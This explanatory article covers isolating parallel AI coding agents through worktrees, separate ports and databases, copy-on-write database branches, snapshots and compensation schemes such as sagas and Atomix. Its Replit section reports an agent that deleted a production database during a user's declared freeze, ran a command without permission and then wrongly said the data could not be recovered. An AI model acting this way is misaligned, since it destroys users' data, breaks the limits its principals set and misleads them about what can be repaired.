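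A branch that passes its tests can still break the program if another branch was merged in the meantime. *How I Run Two AI Coding Agents on One Codebase* (Mopathi, 2026) therefore recommends rebasing before each merge, which replays the agent's commits on top of the current `main`, and then running the full test suite. GitHub's merge queue can automate a similar check by testing each change together with the changes ahead of it.

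### Separate ports, separate databases and assigned files

In the shop example, the setup script could give agent A port 3001 and the database `shop_discounts`, and agent B port 3002 and `shop_delivery`. The agents would no longer disturb each other's tests. But somebody has to write the script, replace every hard-coded reference to port 3000, and create and fill a database for each worktree. Database branches, which share unchanged data with the original, can reduce the time and storage needed for this last step.

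Some programs can only run one copy at a time on a computer. For these, OpenAI suggests handing the work over to the user's own directory, so the agents take turns using the program, as they would with a lock.

A container for each agent solves the port problem more thoroughly, because two containers can each have their own port 3000. Dagger's *Containing Agent Chaos* introduces Container Use, a free tool that gives each agent a container and a git branch. It requires Docker, and Dagger described it as in early development. Codex's cloud version also runs each task in an isolated environment with a clone of the repository, but the user must first push the code to GitHub. Containers don't isolate anything outside them, so two agents whose containers hold the password for the same online test database can still disrupt each other's data. The agents' branches also still have to be merged.

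Mopathi reduces merge conflicts by assigning files to agents. For example, one agent may change only the folders for the checkout feature, not the build settings. A program then compares this list with the changed files in git, which is more reliable than asking the agent. Files that many features need, such as the dependency list, database migrations and public interfaces, go to a single integration task. This avoids competing edits, but agents may have to wait for that task before they can finish. Cursor removed the integrator from its large teams because it had become a bottleneck.

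In a new project, Marcus puts a basic structure on `main` before creating the worktrees, because otherwise each agent builds its own version and the versions conflict in every shared file.

### Disk space and setup time

Creating a worktree takes under a second, compared with 10 to 30 seconds for a clone, according to Hanks in *Codex App*, a guide from a company that sells coding tools. These figures are rough, since the times depend on the size of the project.

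Installing dependencies can take much longer, and each worktree usually needs its own copy. Cursor recommends using a fast package manager and advises against linking to the original copy, because this can cause problems in the main directory. Worktrees save disk space only by sharing the Git history. If a project has 0.2 gigabytes of files and 1.5 gigabytes of dependencies and build output, 15 worktrees take up 25.5 gigabytes and 25 take up 42.5.

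*Codex App Worktree Lifecycle* (April 2026) warns that 10 to 20 sessions a day can cause disk problems within a week. A large repository can hit the disk limit immediately, as Bun's did, so agents working on it still have to share worktrees and need rules for doing so.

### Do worktrees solve the problem or only move it?

Cursor recommends worktrees for running several agents on one repository "without conflicts", which is nearly true when the agents work on separate parts of a project. Geng and Neubig's managed team also did better with worktrees than in a shared workspace.

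The opposing view is that worktrees only delay the problem until the merge. CooperBench supports this for overlapping tasks, since its pairs of agents did badly even with completely separate copies of the files. Anthropic recommends a single session or subagents over a team of agents when the work involves the same files or many dependencies.

Moving a conflict to the merge is still an improvement over a silent lost update, because both versions survive and someone can compare them. It helps less with semantic conflicts, which git doesn't report. Neither view covers the conflicts over the port and the database in steps 3 to 6 of the shop example, which occur while the agents are working and leave nothing in the files for git to detect. Worktrees protect a team's code, but its test results are still unreliable if the agents share one database.

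## Replit and database branching: giving each agent its own copy of the data

A shared database is more dangerous if a live app also depends on it. This was the case on Replit, a platform for building and running apps, where an agent deleted a user's production data in July 2025.

### A deletion during a freeze

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app by telling Replit's agent what he wanted. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not to change anything, and by SaaStr's count he warned it eleven times in capital letters. Nine days into the project, the agent still deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

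heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked" when the database appeared empty and ran `npm run db:push` without permission. A script with this name usually changes a database's structure to match the code. As at PocketOS, the agent composed its explanation after the event. It also doesn't explain why the database looked empty before the command ran.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. According to Fortune (2025), he recovered it himself. Replit's documentation already described a rollback that also reverts database changes, as The Stack pointed out, but SaaStr writes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false answer, he could have permanently lost data that was recoverable. heise online adds that the app was a demo, though the data was real, and that Lemkin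 lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit was using one database for previews, tests and the live app, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The agent therefore had no disposable database to work on. The freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce it.

### What Replit changed

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better rollbacks and a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. Thom writes in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that a single database had made changes simpler.

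Replit now lets the agent change the development database but not the production database. The agent can read live data through a replica, a read-only copy that follows production with a short delay. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit checks the changes made to the development database's structure and flags any that could remove data. It lets the user test the app on a temporary copy of production, waits for approval, and then applies the changes to production.

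With this arrangement, the agent could have deleted only Lemkin's development data, even if it ignored the freeze. But separate databases help only if the agent can't get access to production some other way, as one did at PocketOS. Users can also approve a harmful change without understanding it, especially on a platform for people who don't program. Replit's restriction also presumably doesn't protect data that an app keeps with another provider.

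Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied the address of its database, so the original and the copy changed the same data. The copied `.env` file caused the same problem in the worktree example. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases in June 2026.

The agent also saves checkpoints as it works. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, these include the project's files, the database and the agent's conversation. A rollback never changes the production database. To restore production data, Replit offers point-in-time recovery, which by default can return the data to any second within the last seven days.

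### How a branch shares data with its original

Testing a change on a development database with ten invented customers shows little about how it will affect 100,000 real ones. A full copy of production would be a better test, but it takes time to create and as much storage as the original. Database branches use copy-on-write to avoid most of that time and storage.

A database stores its rows in blocks of fixed size, called pages. In Postgres, a widely used database system, a page normally holds 8 kilobytes. Neon's *Which Postgres platforms support branching a database like Git?* describes a branch as a pointer to the parent's state at one moment:

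1. Creating the branch copies no data. The branch reads the parent's pages as they were at that moment.
2. When an agent changes a row in the branch, the system stores a new version of that page for the branch alone.
3. The branch then reads its own version of the changed pages and shares all the others.
4. If production changes a page, the branch continues to use the old version, so neither sees the other's changes.

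Suppose 20 agents each need a copy of a 100-gigabyte database, and each changes 200 megabytes of pages. Full copies would take up 20 × 100 GB, or 2 terabytes. Branches would need 20 × 0.2 GB, or 4 gigabytes, in addition to the original. An agent can reach 200 megabytes by changing one digit in each of 25,000 rows if every row is on a different page. A migration that rewrites a whole table can copy most of it. The system must also keep any old pages that production has replaced but a branch still uses.

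A developer's blog, fn2, reports that such branches took about 300 milliseconds each to create, and that nine of them took up 454 megabytes in total. Some systems limit the saving. According to Neon, Amazon's Aurora makes up to 15 copy-on-write clones of one source, and any later clones are full copies. In the example, full copies for the last five agents would take up 500 gigabytes.

Branches would have solved the database problem in the worktree example. One agent could rename the `price` column in its own branch, and the other agent's tests would still find the old name.

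In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) report that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people and undid their changes 50 times as often. Branches let agents try out alternatives. An agent that has to find a new crew for a delayed flight, for example, could test many reassignments and keep one. Liu and colleagues expect agents to need thousands of nearly identical branches at once and to discard almost all of them. They consider this far beyond what current copy-on-write systems can handle. Their paper proposes research on databases that could support it, but doesn't test a finished one.

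A branch of production also contains the customers' personal data. Every agent with a branch can read it, and whatever an agent reads enters the model's context. If a customer asks the shop to erase their details, deleting them from production doesn't remove them from existing branches. Neon offers branches that copy the database's structure but no rows. It also has anonymised branches, which overwrite selected personal data, as one of its engineers explains on Hacker News. But invented or overwritten data may lack the unusual values that would make a migration fail.

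### Why teams discard the branch's data

Suppose a shop has ten umbrellas in stock when an agent creates a branch. The agent places a test order, so its branch shows nine. Meanwhile, customers buy six, so production shows four. A program that merged the databases the way git merges files would find two different changes to the same number. The correct stock count is four because the test order wasn't real. If it had been, the count would be three. The numbers alone don't show whether the order was real. New rows can also conflict, since each database may have given the ID 5001 to a different order.

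Programmers can stop changing a file while somebody merges it, but a shop's customers keep placing orders. If the team replaced production with the agent's branch at 11:00, it would lose every order placed since 9:00, which would be a lost update affecting the whole database.

Teams therefore usually keep the migration, run it again on production and discard the branch's data. Replit's publishing step similarly changes the structure of the production database and keeps the live rows. Longoria (2025), in *Promoting Postgres Changes Safely From Multiple Environments to Production*, calls this transfer especially tricky on platforms like Replit, where one user may be building several versions of an app.

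Replit compares the two database structures rather than repeating the agent's steps. If the agent renamed `price` to `list_price`, the comparison finds one column missing and one added, so Replit asks the user whether this was a rename. If the user doesn't confirm it, the publishing step drops the old column with all its prices.

### When the migration passes on the branch and fails on live data

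A correct test can also go out of date:

1. At 9:00 an agent creates a branch. All 40,000 customers have different email addresses.
2. The agent writes a migration that forbids duplicate addresses and runs it successfully on the branch.
3. At 10:15 a customer who has forgotten their password opens a second account with the same address.
4. At 11:00 the team runs the migration on production. The database rejects it because two rows now break the rule.

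The branch worked perfectly, but the agent relied on a stale read. Testing on a new branch just before publishing would shorten the time between the test and the release but not eliminate it. It is safer to make the app reject duplicates first, then clean up the existing ones, and add the rule to the database last.

Replit similarly warns that a column's type can't change if some existing values don't fit the new type, and that a new required field needs a default value if the table already has rows. An empty development table would reveal neither problem. Replit's publishing step also doesn't copy triggers, which are actions the database performs automatically when data changes, so an app can pass tests that rely on a trigger missing from production.

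The branch also has no shoppers, so a migration that blocks the orders table for two minutes disrupts no one there, even though it would stop checkout in production.

### What restoring a snapshot erases

A snapshot saves a state so that somebody can return to it. Snapshots differ in how much they cover.

| Snapshot | What it restores | What it does not restore |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Files and installed software | Running programs, databases elsewhere |
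| Whole machine | Files, memory and running programs | Anything outside the machine |
| Replit checkpoint | Project files, development database, agent's memory | Production database |
| Replit point-in-time recovery | Production database | The app's code |

File snapshots save developers from repeating setup work. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, lets them prepare an environment once and start many isolated copies from it. Snapshots of whole machines can also preserve running programs, so an agent can resume its work later.

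Restoring a snapshot is safe when the agent is the only actor, but with shared state it can destroy other people's work. Suppose the agent changes the retries in the settings file from 3 to 5 at 10:04, and the user changes the timeout from 30 to 60 at 10:20. The agent's change turns out to be wrong, so somebody restores the snapshot from 10:00. This sets the retries back to 3, but it also sets the timeout back to 30, undoing the user's change.

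*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested several ways to undo an agent's edit after another writer had changed the same file. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later work. A three-way merge, which compares the saved version with the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's when they were in separate paragraphs. It left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had since added to it. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so a check against the starting state would have reported a perfect recovery. These were small tests on local files and databases, and no two actors wrote at the same moment.

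The same choice arises with a live database. Suppose an agent deletes the customers table at 14:00, nobody notices until 16:00, and the shop takes 120 orders in between. Replit's point-in-time recovery replaces the live data, so restoring the database to its 13:59 state would bring back the customers but remove the orders. Replit also warns that users can't return to a later state after such a restore. Databricks instead puts the restored data in a new branch and leaves the current database unchanged, so the team can copy the customers back and keep the 120 orders. This takes more work but is much better if other actors have been using the database.

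Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Somebody must have recorded the old state in full, the person or agent undoing the change must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. PocketOS did not meet the second condition, because only Railway could recover the recent data. Sending an email to a customer violates the third condition.

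### Effects outside the branch

A database branch isolates the rows, but not the calls that an app makes to other companies' services. For example, an agent might use a branch to test a feature that reminds customers about unpaid bills. The branch contains their real addresses, so if the app has the password for the company's mail service, the test sends real reminders. An app on a branch can also charge a real credit card. Developers can replace those services with imitations or use a payment provider's test mode, if it has one.

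*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running, notes that such effects often can't literally be undone because the agent doesn't own them. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined had any rollback mechanism. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in the most severe class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts, and when one of the two reviewed 148 tools with an AI's help, only 75 of his ratings matched the drafts.

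Rolling back the agent can make matters worse. If an agent sends an invoice and somebody then restores a checkpoint from before that step, the agent's memory no longer includes the invoice. The customer still has it, and the agent may send another.

A dry run shows what an action would do without performing it. If a dry run of the reminder feature lists 412 recipients and the user expected 12, the user can cancel the real run. A customer may pay between the dry run and the real run, so the real run should check each bill again.

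### Cancelling afterwards or waiting to send

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates compensation with an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. If the booking fails, the agent can cancel the reservations it has already made, but the hotel may keep a cancellation fee and the email cannot be unsent.

The usual design, called a saga, dates from 1987. Each step has a compensating action that offsets it, and after a failure the system runs these actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two versions for agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work, while STRATUS has a separate agent that keeps a list of completed actions and undoes them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the right compensating action, because the model can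 make one up.

Atomix combines compensation with staged commits, in which some effects wait until the whole task is ready. The system makes reservations immediately because it can cancel them. It queues an email instead and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the task succeeds, the system sends the email; otherwise, it discards it. Before committing, the system also checks that all earlier work on the same resources has finished.

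Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should never have gone out because the task was later abandoned.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that were supposed to go out. Two older methods matched Atomix's zero, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much depends on a developer labelling each tool correctly.

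In another test, four agents worked on the same orders. Locking each call separately left 4.91 conflicts per run, almost as many as no protection (4.97), because the agents released the lock between reading and writing. Atomix left no conflicts. In a customer service benchmark where 30% of tool calls had faults, GPT-4.1 finished 57% of tasks cleanly with Atomix, compared with 53% with checkpoint replay and at most 7% with six other methods. With only 30 tasks per method, the difference between 57% and 53% is one task.

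Holding effects back has limits. Two emails can't go out as one indivisible step, so the second may fail after the first has arrived. An agent also can't hold back an email if it needs the reply to continue, as when it asks a colleague which of two settings to keep.

### When the agent doesn't know whether it paid

All these methods require knowing which actions took place. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when this is unknown. In one example, an agent renews a subscription, the payment service takes the money, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer pays twice.

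Sah and colleagues ran each trial twice, once normally and once with such a lost confirmation. Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. Only 46.7% of those successful trials also succeeded when the confirmation was lost. With a simple rule that repeats any failed call, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate effect. That figure reflects the retry rule more than the models' judgement, but many agent programs use such a rule.

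A common remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that stays the same when the agent repeats a request. A service that recognises the label returns the earlier result instead of charging again. On the three test tasks whose services supported these keys, Sah and colleagues found no duplicates, and every run that had succeeded without the fault also succeeded after it. But across all 12 tasks, keys reduced duplicates only from 53.3% to 45.4%, because most of the services did not support them.
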